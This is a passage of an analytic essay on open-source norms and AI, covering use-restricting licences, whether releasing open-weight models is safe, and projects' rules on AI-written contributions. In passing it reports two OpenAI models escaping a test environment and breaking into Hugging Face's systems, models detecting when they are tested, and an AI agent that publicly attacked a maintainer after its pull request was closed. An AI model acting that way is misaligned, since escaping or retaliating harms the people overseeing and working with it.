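| Model to application (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) | The copyright notice of a permissively licensed model | 5.75% |

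The study tracks labels, so its 4.2 percent figure does not measure how often developers break the law. An application that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face each time it runs may not distribute the model, in which case its developer may not have to attach the model's terms. The sample is also unusual, since only about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Jewitt and colleagues found only 0.4 percent in 2025, but in a different sample, so the higher figure does not show that developers became more careful.

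Developers neglect easy conditions too. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked cases where a model came with both, and found that 5.75 percent of the applications built on it kept the notice. Developers probably pay little attention to any of a model's licence terms, rather than rejecting use restrictions in particular. But while a lost copyright notice deprives an author of credit, a use restriction that nobody passes on can't discourage the harmful use it was written for.

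### The argument for changing clause 6

Someone who wants the OSI to accept restrictions on use could argue as follows.

1. People can do serious harm with open models.
2. The law allows some of this harm or fails to stop it.
3. Licence restrictions would prevent some of it.
4. They would prevent more harm than they caused.
5. They can't do this well unless licences that contain them count as open source.

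Few people deny that open models can do harm. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and available the models are, since people misuse widely available proprietary models too. That matters for deciding what to release, but a licensor could still reasonably want to forbid harmful uses.

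The law leaves gaps. Crime prediction, for example, is legal in many places, and people who think it unjust may wait years for a legislature to agree. Perens would tell them to keep lobbying. Stallman objects to private control in principle, and compares it to selling pens with conditions on what people may write. A supporter of RAIL could answer that the owner of a model isn't obliged to give it to anyone, so giving it away with conditions takes nothing from users that they had before. This answer is fair for a single model, but less convincing if many owners do the same and the public comes to depend on what they allow.

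The claim that restrictions prevent harm has the least evidence behind it. If a company sells crime-prediction software to police forces and its lawyers notice that the model's licence forbids this use, they will probably tell the company to stop using that model. But about three-fifths of licensed models have no such restriction, so the company can switch to one of those. The restriction prevents the harm only if the alternatives are much worse or much more expensive. Even then, somebody has to notice the breach, and McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, say that tools for doing so are "severely lacking". A program that scans code can find a restricted model in an application, but it can't easily detect how the customer is using it.

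Restrictions also constrain people who do no harm. AI2 first released its Dolma dataset under a licence that restricted use. According to McDuff and colleagues, it could release the OLMo models trained on that data under the Apache licence only after it switched Dolma to an open licence. The Fair AI Public License has a second edition for models derived from Stable Diffusion, which lists prohibited uses to match that model's terms. The licence's publisher warns that this edition is not a free software licence and should be used only for such models (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*).

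These problems are smaller than Stallman's spinach example suggests, because the restrictions overlap. McDuff and colleagues found similar wording in many of the licences, and a standard list of forbidden uses would reduce the problems further. But agreeing on a list again raises the question of who decides what to forbid, which Smith and colleagues describe as central to the debate over "responsible" open source.

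It is also unclear why restrictions on use need the OSI's approval. Developers can already publish models under RAIL licences, and tens of thousands of models carry restrictions. Clause 6 only means that these models aren't open source. Approval would make distributions like Debian more willing to ship them, and they could benefit from laws that treat open-source models more leniently. But it would also make the label less useful to people who rely on it to avoid checking whether a licence allows their use.

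On this evidence, the case for changing clause 6 is weak. A well-documented example of a company that gave up a harmful use because of a licence, and couldn't simply switch models, would make it stronger. The OSI and the FSF have both kept use neutrality. The FSF took until April 2026, about four years after OpenRAIL-M appeared, to publish a statement calling RAIL licences nonfree and unethical (reposted in *RAIL*, wxie, 2026). The delay probably did little damage, because the old norm applied all along.

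### Restricting use while licences stay neutral

Laws can restrict use without changing the licence, and they bind people who never agreed to any terms. Stallman and Perens both rely on laws for this. A law against a particular use of AI applies equally to open and proprietary models, so a company can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. But laws apply only within national borders and legislatures are slow, so they work best for harms that people already understand.

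Another option is a separate label. Linåker and colleagues note that the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for public benefit, requires evidence of ethical use in its own definition of open-source AI. A government that wants this assurance can ask for the label when it buys software, and the OSI doesn't have to change anything. The label has no effect on users who don't need the alliance's approval.

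Developers can also control who gets a model. If owners need their restrictions to hold, Jewitt and colleagues advise using contracts or gated access, where people need approval before they can download the files. But an open licence weakens gating. Under clause 7 of the OSD, everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without any further agreement, so the first person approved may lawfully post the files elsewhere. Hosting platforms can likewise remove a model from their own site but not from other people's computers.

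An online interface gives the developer much more control, since users send requests and never receive the weights. The developer can refuse a customer or block certain kinds of request, but a model offered only this way is no longer open.

Stallman points out that freedom 0 also lets developers choose what their software can do. A programmer need not write a feature that mainly serves purposes they dislike. McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't track how people use their models may instead try to make them perform badly in dangerous areas. This also protects against people who ignore licences, provided they can't train the ability back in. As with offering only an online interface, developers have to choose this before they publish the weights.

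## Free release: whether publishing makes AI safer, as it often does software

An open licence settles what people may do with a program once they have it, but not whether the developer publishes it. Publication follows a separate norm, free release. Open-source developers usually release code early, to everyone and permanently, since nobody can take back copies handed out under an open licence. The Open Source Definition requires use neutrality but not free release, so a programmer may keep her work private for years without breaking any rule.

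Eric Raymond gave the best-known defence of the norm in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He had noticed that Torvalds sometimes released more than one version of Linux in a day, and he concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Applied to security, the argument is that a stranger who reads the code may spot a flaw the author missed, and the author can then fix it for everyone. Keeping the code secret would exclude most of the people willing to help, while attackers could still search the compiled program for weaknesses.

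Sometimes nobody looks. The Heartbleed flaw sat in the public code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two years before anyone reported it in April 2014. But the maintainers then published a fix at once. The security argument for free release therefore rests less on the number of readers than on what happens after one of them finds something. It assumes that:

1. defenders can fix the flaw;
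2. the fix reaches the people who need it;
3. defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.

### Whether the argument carries over to models

Nobody can read weights line by line, but people who have them can run tests that an online interface doesn't allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on a model's internal workings, and testers who attack their own copy with the tools a real attacker would use. Outsiders do find flaws this way. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The model also blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the US models CAISI compared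 it with.

Fixing such a flaw is harder than finding it. Z.AI could train a more cautious version, but users can remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues list making safeguards durable as an unsolved technical problem.

Even a perfect fix might not reach the right people. Someone who runs a flawed web server wants the update because the flaw exposes her own machine. But if the flaw is that a model helps with cyberattacks, the attacker would have to install the update, and he has little reason to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways the developer of a closed model can respond to misuse: watch for abuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

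Defenders can still fix the target instead of the model. A bank that patches its servers is safer whichever model an attacker uses, so the software argument partly holds for cyberattacks. It holds much less well for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body. Tse and colleagues suggest making DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but a society has to build such defences before it needs them.

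Whether defenders gain more than attackers is disputed even for cyberattacks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites the incident to argue that closed models' guardrails can weaken security, because they may stop a defender from using the model to find and patch a vulnerability. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does.

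An experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers fix flaws in public code, and users receive the fixes later in an update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, turned fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Publishing the fix early, which is normal in open development, gave the attacker the information he needed. A closed model of similar skill could read the same public code, but its developer could at least try to block the request.

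### What Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned the comparison with software before any of these models existed. AI researchers were then borrowing ideas from computer security, where specialists had debated for decades whether to publish the flaws they found and had mostly settled on publishing after warning the vendor.

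Shevlane and Dafoe replied that publication helps both attackers and defenders, and that the balance differs between fields. It depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, and on whether anyone will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. When a flaw is in software, the vendor can often write a complete fix and send it to every customer. AI research may instead expose weaknesses in people or institutions. If a program can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, for example, no vendor can send out an update that makes people suspicious of such calls. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only that nobody could assume from the experience of software that publishing AI research does more good than harm.

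Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, at a time when language models could barely write working code, and two replies to them have since become stronger. The first is that much of the current worry about open models concerns attacks on software, where fixes exist. The second is that AI can help write those fixes, so publishing a model may increase the supply of fixes as well as the number of attacks. Neither reply addresses the problem of spreading fixes, such as when a hospital installs one too late, which was already on Shevlane and Dafoe's list.

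### Marginal risk

Four years later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies of misuse should measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. We learn little from a model explaining how to write a convincing fraudulent email, because fraudsters could already write such emails.

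Under their test, researchers first identify a threat, then describe how serious it already is without open models and which defences already exist. They then look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could deal with it, and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Most of the studies had skipped some steps, so the evidence was not enough to show how much risk open models added.

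This was a fair criticism of the studies, but thin evidence does not show that the risk is small. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as proof of safety, because a developer cannot withdraw a released model once clear evidence of harm appears.

Measuring each release against the risk that already exists can also hide how much that risk grows over time. If each new open model raises the existing risk by 5 percent, each release looks harmless, but ten of them raise the risk by 63 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still monitor and refuse its users. On that view, releasing an open model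 adds risk even if an equally capable closed model is already available.

The test remains useful for models far behind the best. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend only light checks for those, arguing that they add little to what is already cheap and available. How much a new open model adds therefore depends heavily on how far it trails the closed ones.

### How many months open models trail

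The usual method is to match an open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then count the months between their releases. AISI did this in July 2026 with two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a novice to work for someone with over ten years' experience. In the other, models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

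GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. On the long attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking.

Other estimates make the trend less clear. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it had estimated in October 2025. According to FutureSearch, CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind, while AISI had put it five months behind on the short hacking tasks.

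| Tester | Open model | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

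AISI treats the lag of four to seven months as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before similar models become available without safeguards. The lag is well under the year or so that comparable models take to reach home computers, and few open-source norms have spread in so few months.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says its figures can't predict whether open models will repeat them. The next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading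 closed models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with those tasks.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which had no deliberately planted flaw. If these are closed models, as the leaders in AISI's tests have always been, and open models stay four to seven months behind, open models could do the same by the middle of 2027.

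### Tests before release and filtered training data

A developer that can't recall a published model can at least find out beforehand what the worst user could do with it. OpenAI tried this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe how they made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company already considered below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. After these tests, OpenAI decided to release the gpt-oss models.

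This tests marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues wanted, and is much more informative than testing whether a model with its safeguards intact will help. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and stood to gain from the release. The result also goes out of date quickly, because people can later connect a released model to better tools. Tse and colleagues add that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

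Other developers have published less. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They also compare Anthropic, which warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, with DeepSeek, which published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that two companies can treat similarly capable models in opposite ways. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous, because general benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model can help people make weapons.

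Filtering the training data is more promising, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't give a user access to knowledge the model never learned. Developers take out hazardous texts, such as detailed accounts of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, before they train the model. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data were much harder to make dangerous than models that developers had tried to correct after training, and they did equally well on unrelated tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one of these studies, found that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the alternatives.

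A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which texts lead to which abilities. Filtering is probably best suited to specialised knowledge that most users won't miss, such as virology. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model that can't recognise security flaws is no use to defenders either, and the security case for openness depends on defenders being able to use the model.

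### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, nevertheless expected attackers to benefit more, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

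Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining security-testing software, which lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorised access to models' online interfaces. Attackers reportedly used one of the testing tools, Artex, in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

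The prices fit this account. In AISI's comparison, one full attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An attacker who tries thousands of badly defended targets may choose the cheapest model that works over the best one.

The report is the clearest evidence so far that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show how much those models added. The NCSC named illegal resellers alongside open models, so some attackers would presumably have used closed models if no open ones had existed. They would have paid more, and a developer that discovered a reseller could have cut it off. The testing tools could also have caused much of the rise. Counting attacks by type of model would help separate these causes.

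According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports the optimists on one point, since defenders could have fixed the flaws. But many organisations have not followed good practice, even though it has been available for years. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password that would have gone unnoticed for years. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

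"Nearly everything" may also be too strong because the NCSC can only describe attacks that someone detected. It says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter. If quieter attacks already occur, the sample leaves out the ones that good practice is least likely to stop.

### Staged release and the call for more open models

Two proposals would keep free release for most models and add conditions for the most capable. Tse and colleagues, of the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after every precaution, including the risk from versions that other people modify. Developers fully release models in the green zone, release those in the yellow zone in stages or only to people they have vetted, and suspend the release of those in the red zone.

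The same model can move between zones, because Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society can absorb the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish while most hospitals run unpatched software might be acceptable a year later, if those hospitals have patched it by then. This builds AISI's idea of preparation time into the decision to publish.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, would also let developers release more only as they demonstrate more safety. But they want government institutes such as AISI to define the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Researchers who need a riskier model could apply for access, as they already do for medical records in UK Biobank. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

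Z.AI cites its GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. The company first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it through an online interface, and published the weights last. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits came from the same model, about ten weeks after Z.AI's statement on the release. Staging therefore gives defenders more time but does not reduce what attackers eventually get. If the lag is four to seven months, each extra month adds 14 to 25 percent to the preparation time, which helps only if defenders use it.

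In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), published in September, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) joined a university-led group in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models. The OSI argues that these models promote competition through local control and lower costs, but its announcement mentions neither misuse nor any conditions for release. Two months earlier, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, companies had made a similar case in an open letter. Two dozen companies and organisations signed at first, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026). The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, adds that customers of open models avoid being locked into one supplier.

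These benefits are real, and the two frameworks acknowledge most of them. A small firm that wants to keep its data on its own computers can usually do so with a model well behind the best, and Tse and colleagues would release such models in full. The conflict concerns only the strongest models, and even there a delay of a few weeks does little harm to competition if the developer then releases the weights. The harm is much greater when a model stays in the red zone, because the developer's closed rivals can keep selling theirs.

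The OSI could support staged release without changing any definition, since the OSD doesn't say when a developer must publish or who may test the program first. An open licence lets people pass the files on, so a developer that wanted to vet who downloads them would have to use a closed licence until it was ready for a full release.

### Who could adopt a norm of conditional release

Thousands of people write open-source software, but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier. Having so few companies should make it easier to agree on a rule, but it also means that the volunteers who uphold the norm of free release have little say over the most important releases.

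A rule against releasing dangerous models can fail if a single company breaks it, because a release can't be undone. Suppose eight developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold back is only 43 percent. In practice, companies influence one another's decisions. A firm may hold back because its rivals do, or publish because a rival already has and its own release would now add little risk. This marginal-risk argument gives firms a respectable reason to publish, so the least cautious developer can end up setting the standard for the others.

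Companies have known about staged release since 2019, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four steps over nine months. Seven years later, they have several frameworks but no shared rule. Smith and colleagues brought together people from universities, companies and public bodies to discuss openness in AI, and found that participants disagreed about whether it should be mandatory or conditional. More discussion may not resolve this, because the two sides want openness for different reasons.

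Governments could bind the companies that refuse. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that Anthropic, which did not sign the July letter, opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web it reportedly covers only certain closed ones. That leaves out open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A national rule would also have limited reach, because the strongest open models in the 2026 tests came from Chinese companies, and anyone abroad can download the weights once they are published.

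## Human accountability for contributions: how projects responded to AI-written code

Volunteers decide what enters their own projects, though they have little influence on which models companies publish. They rely on a norm of human accountability, under which a person vouches for each contribution, understands it and answers for it if something goes wrong. Linux kernel contributors have put part of this norm in writing since 2004 by signing off their changes. Most projects hardly needed a written rule, because few people could produce a plausible patch without first learning something about the program.

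### Why cheap code strains the norm

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) explains that maintainers used to take the effort behind a patch as a sign that the patch was worth reading, and that a newcomer was worth teaching even if the patch was poor. A language model can now write the patch, its description and the replies to the reviewer's questions, so a polished submission is much weaker evidence that anyone has put in that effort.

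In their account, a review is worthwhile if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time it takes, or *p* × *V* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the patch is good, *V* is the time a good patch saves the project, and *c* is the time the review takes. Suppose a review takes one hour and a good patch saves five. If half the patches are good, the project gains an average of an hour and a half per review. If code becomes easier to produce and the share of good patches falls to one in ten, the project loses an average of half an hour per review, even though each review still takes an hour.

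*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular GitHub projects. It fitted a statistical model to weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, then compared the model's projection for 2025 with the actual figures. The projects received 6.8 percent more pull requests than projected. Among people who submitted only once to a project, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18 percent below the projection, or roughly 41 in every hundred instead of 50.

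The increase in 2025 was small, although the paper's title compares the influx to an attack that floods a server with requests. The 294 projects together received about 520 extra pull requests a week, fewer than two each. Only about 25 of these came from one-time contributors, or one per project every twelve weeks. For the average project, the falling share of one-time contributors' work that it could use was therefore a bigger problem than the number of those contributors. The study has no comparison group, so AI may not explain the whole change.

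Reviewing also takes less time than before. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) says that the Linux Foundation published a Red Hat-funded survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers in October 2026. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that people who use AI said it roughly halved the time they spend writing code and cut review time by more than 40 percent. If both estimates are right, review time has risen by only about a fifth relative to writing time. The imbalance is much worse when a contributor spends a few minutes on a patch and doesn't check it, because the maintainer then has to do that checking too.

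### How many bad submissions there are

Maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. Those in projects with more than 50 contributors estimated close to a third, and they worried more about burnout than about the code.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, instead counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", the common word for low-value AI output. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label. After they removed 173 false matches by hand, 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects remained. Two Python projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and Click, accounted for 42 percent of them. The monthly count rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 62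 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

Raskin and colleagues' count of 76 projects in 10,000 suggests a much smaller problem than the survey's one pull request in four. They call their figures a lower bound because the count misses maintainers who close bad submissions without labelling them. The survey could overstate the problem, since people annoyed by AI submissions may be more willing to respond. The two results therefore leave a wide range for the true figure.

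Maintainers merged fewer than 1 percent of the marked pull requests and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. The typical marked pull request changed two files in a single commit, the same as the typical pull request in a study from before AI coding tools, so size does little to help reviewers spot them. Maintainers gave no reason for the mark in 439 cases, and in 117 they marked the work because it looked AI-generated.

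Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9 percent of the sampled submissions, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure disclosure in AI-assisted work generally, because the sample contains only submissions that maintainers considered slop, and some of the projects may not have required disclosure. In the Linux Foundation's survey, about one in five contributors said they never mention AI. Maintainers want disclosure, though. In an April survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software, over half of the respondents thought that contributors should always disclose AI assistance.

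### Bans, disclosure rules and limits on who may submit

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Apache Software Foundation recommended that contributors add a "Generated-by" label to AI-written code. Manita and Amari (2026) note in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that the OpenInfra Foundation later copied the label and made it compulsory.

Gentoo, another volunteer-built version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024, and Servo, a browser engine, had a similar ban by 2025. Robles and German chose a varied sample of 209 projects with AI policies and found that 42 had bans. Among those with bans, 81 percent cited the burden on maintainers, 79 percent code quality and 57 percent copyright. The developers of the Zig programming language also argue that reviewing AI-written patches does not help them gain new, trustworthy contributors. If they are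 right, reviewing even a correct patch can be a poor use of time.

The Linux kernel and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, allow AI-assisted contributions but hold the human contributor responsible for them. Kernel contributors sign off on the change themselves and add an "Assisted-by" line. LLVM contributors must label what the model wrote, read all of it before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. They may not use AI on issues reserved for beginners, because those issues exist to teach people the code.

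A narrower rule allows contributors to use AI but not to submit its output. Gard Spreemann, a Debian developer, proposed such a rule in 2026, citing the policies of the GCC compiler and the Rust language as models. Under his proposal, a developer could ask a model to explain a bug or criticise a draft, but would have to write the contribution personally. This makes it more likely that contributors understand their work, although reviewers still can't see whether they wrote it themselves.

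GitHub's controls let maintainers restrict pull requests without anyone having to recognise AI-written code. On 13 February 2026 it introduced settings that let maintainers close pull requests to outsiders or turn them off. On 17 June it added a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access may have open. PocketBase, a small database program, now accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators and asks everyone else to open a discussion with a link to their own copy of the code.

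The cap mainly restricts people who submit in bulk, but most contributors in the data from Raskin and colleagues had only one marked pull request. Even a lifetime limit of one per person in each project would have stopped only about a third of the 1,786 marked pull requests. There were 327 in June and 335 in July, so the cap had no visible early effect, though the study doesn't record which projects used it.

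Only a minority of open-source AI policies ban AI-written code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collected 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these, 83.3 percent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbade it. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it, and 48.8 percent required disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier count of 118 policies, found that 78 percent were permissive, so there is no sign of a general turn towards bans.

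Many projects are stricter about prose than about code. Twice as many policies forbid AI-written messages to maintainers as permit them. Robles and German explain that this strictness makes sense for bug reports because tests can catch faulty code, but a maintainer can expose an invented bug only by trying to reproduce it.

### Debian's vote

Debian's developers considered most of these approaches before they chose one. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum drafted a general resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions. In the thread *GR: Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), he kept this question separate from whether Debian should ship AI models, which it had left unresolved the year before. Thorsten Glaser resubmitted his 2025 text, under which code written with a model could be no freer than the model. Ansgar (2026) replied that this would ban the Linux kernel, Python, LLVM and everything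 that depends on them. Nussbaum's draft did not lead to a vote.

Formal discussion began on 23 July, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August. By then there were eight options, plus "none of the above". Developers rank the options on their ballots, and they may rank several as equal. The count then has three steps:

1. Enough ballots must rank an option above "none of the above". The threshold is 3 × √*n* / 2, where *n* is the number of developers. With 1,045 developers it was 48.5, and every option passed.
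2. An option must also beat "none of the above" by the required majority. A ban written into the Social Contract needed three to one, and the others needed a simple majority.
3. The count compares the remaining options in pairs. An option that more voters prefer to each of its rivals wins. If the preferences form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), Debian discards the weakest defeats until there is a winner.

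In Debian's August vote, option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other option, so there was no circle of options each beating the next. The table gives Debian's counts, and each pair of numbers starts with the votes for the option in the first column.

| Option | Against "none of the above" | Against option 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban AI-assisted contributions through the Social Contract | 144 to 257 | 115 to 287 |
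| 2. Allow them with conditions | 267 to 139 | 148 to 203 |
| 3. Reject AI as far as practical | 176 to 230 | 127 to 272 |
| 4. Accept them for Debian's own work | 259 to 146 | 115 to 232 |
| 5. Responsible use | 281 to 126 | – |
| 6. Discourage AI use without forbidding it | 276 to 133 | 130 to 210 |
| 7. Refuse AI output but allow AI as an aid | 213 to 192 | 139 to 251 |
| 8. Discourage AI use because of the climate | 225 to 176 | 154 to 244 |

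The ban fell well short of even a simple majority, so the three-to-one rule did not decide the outcome. Option 7 (Spreemann's proposal) beat "none of the above" by 21 votes, so if it had been the only option and developers had voted the same way, Debian would now refuse AI-written contributions. It lost because other developers had proposed looser rules that more voters preferred. The result of a yes-or-no vote would have depended heavily on who wrote the question.

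One developer, Hertzog (2026), published his ballot in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*. He wrote that he would make language models disappear if he could, but he expected a ban to put off newcomers and drive away some existing contributors. He ranked options 2 and 4 highest, then 6 and 8, then option 5, the eventual winner, and put the three most restrictive options below "none of the above". His ballot therefore counted for option 2 over option 5, but for option 5 over the bans and over no decision.

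Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test a model's output before submitting it, and they remain responsible for its quality and licensing. They should not give private messages, keys or embargoed security reports to outside AI services without explicit authorisation. Anyone planning a mass change should discuss it first, and a person should oversee and answer for any automated process.

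Most of this restates what Debian already expected. The clause on secrets applies an existing duty to a new kind of outsider, and Debian already had a procedure for discussing mass bug reports. Disclosure stayed voluntary. Option 2 would have said that contributors "should" disclose substantial AI assistance, and only option 3 would have required it. As Pogorelec points out, a reviewer therefore has the same evidence as a year earlier, which is the submitted change itself.

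A voluntary rule may work better at Debian than elsewhere because its developers have usually checked each other's identities, and those who keep uploading careless work risk their reputation and upload rights. A stranger on GitHub may have neither to lose, and can open another account.

The text also lets Debian's developers tighten or loosen the rules by ordinary consensus, so they need to vote on another general resolution only if they can't agree.

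### Submissions with no person behind them

In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it two days later because matplotlib does not allow agents to interact with the project directly. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of insecurity.

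The same account also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy had adopted its first AI policy weeks earlier, and the policy assumed that a person was using the tool. SymPy's developers rejected the submission anyway, but one of them pointed out on the mailing list that "no human will be held accountable" in such a case. Jassem Manita proposed an amendment the next day. SymPy closed it without merging, and the question was still open in May.

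The missing clause probably did little harm, because a rule that a person must understand and answer for each contribution already excludes contributions that no one answers for. SymPy's developers could therefore apply the norm before they had written down how it covered agents. Other projects have made the exclusion explicit. In their contribution guide, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and follows the guide.

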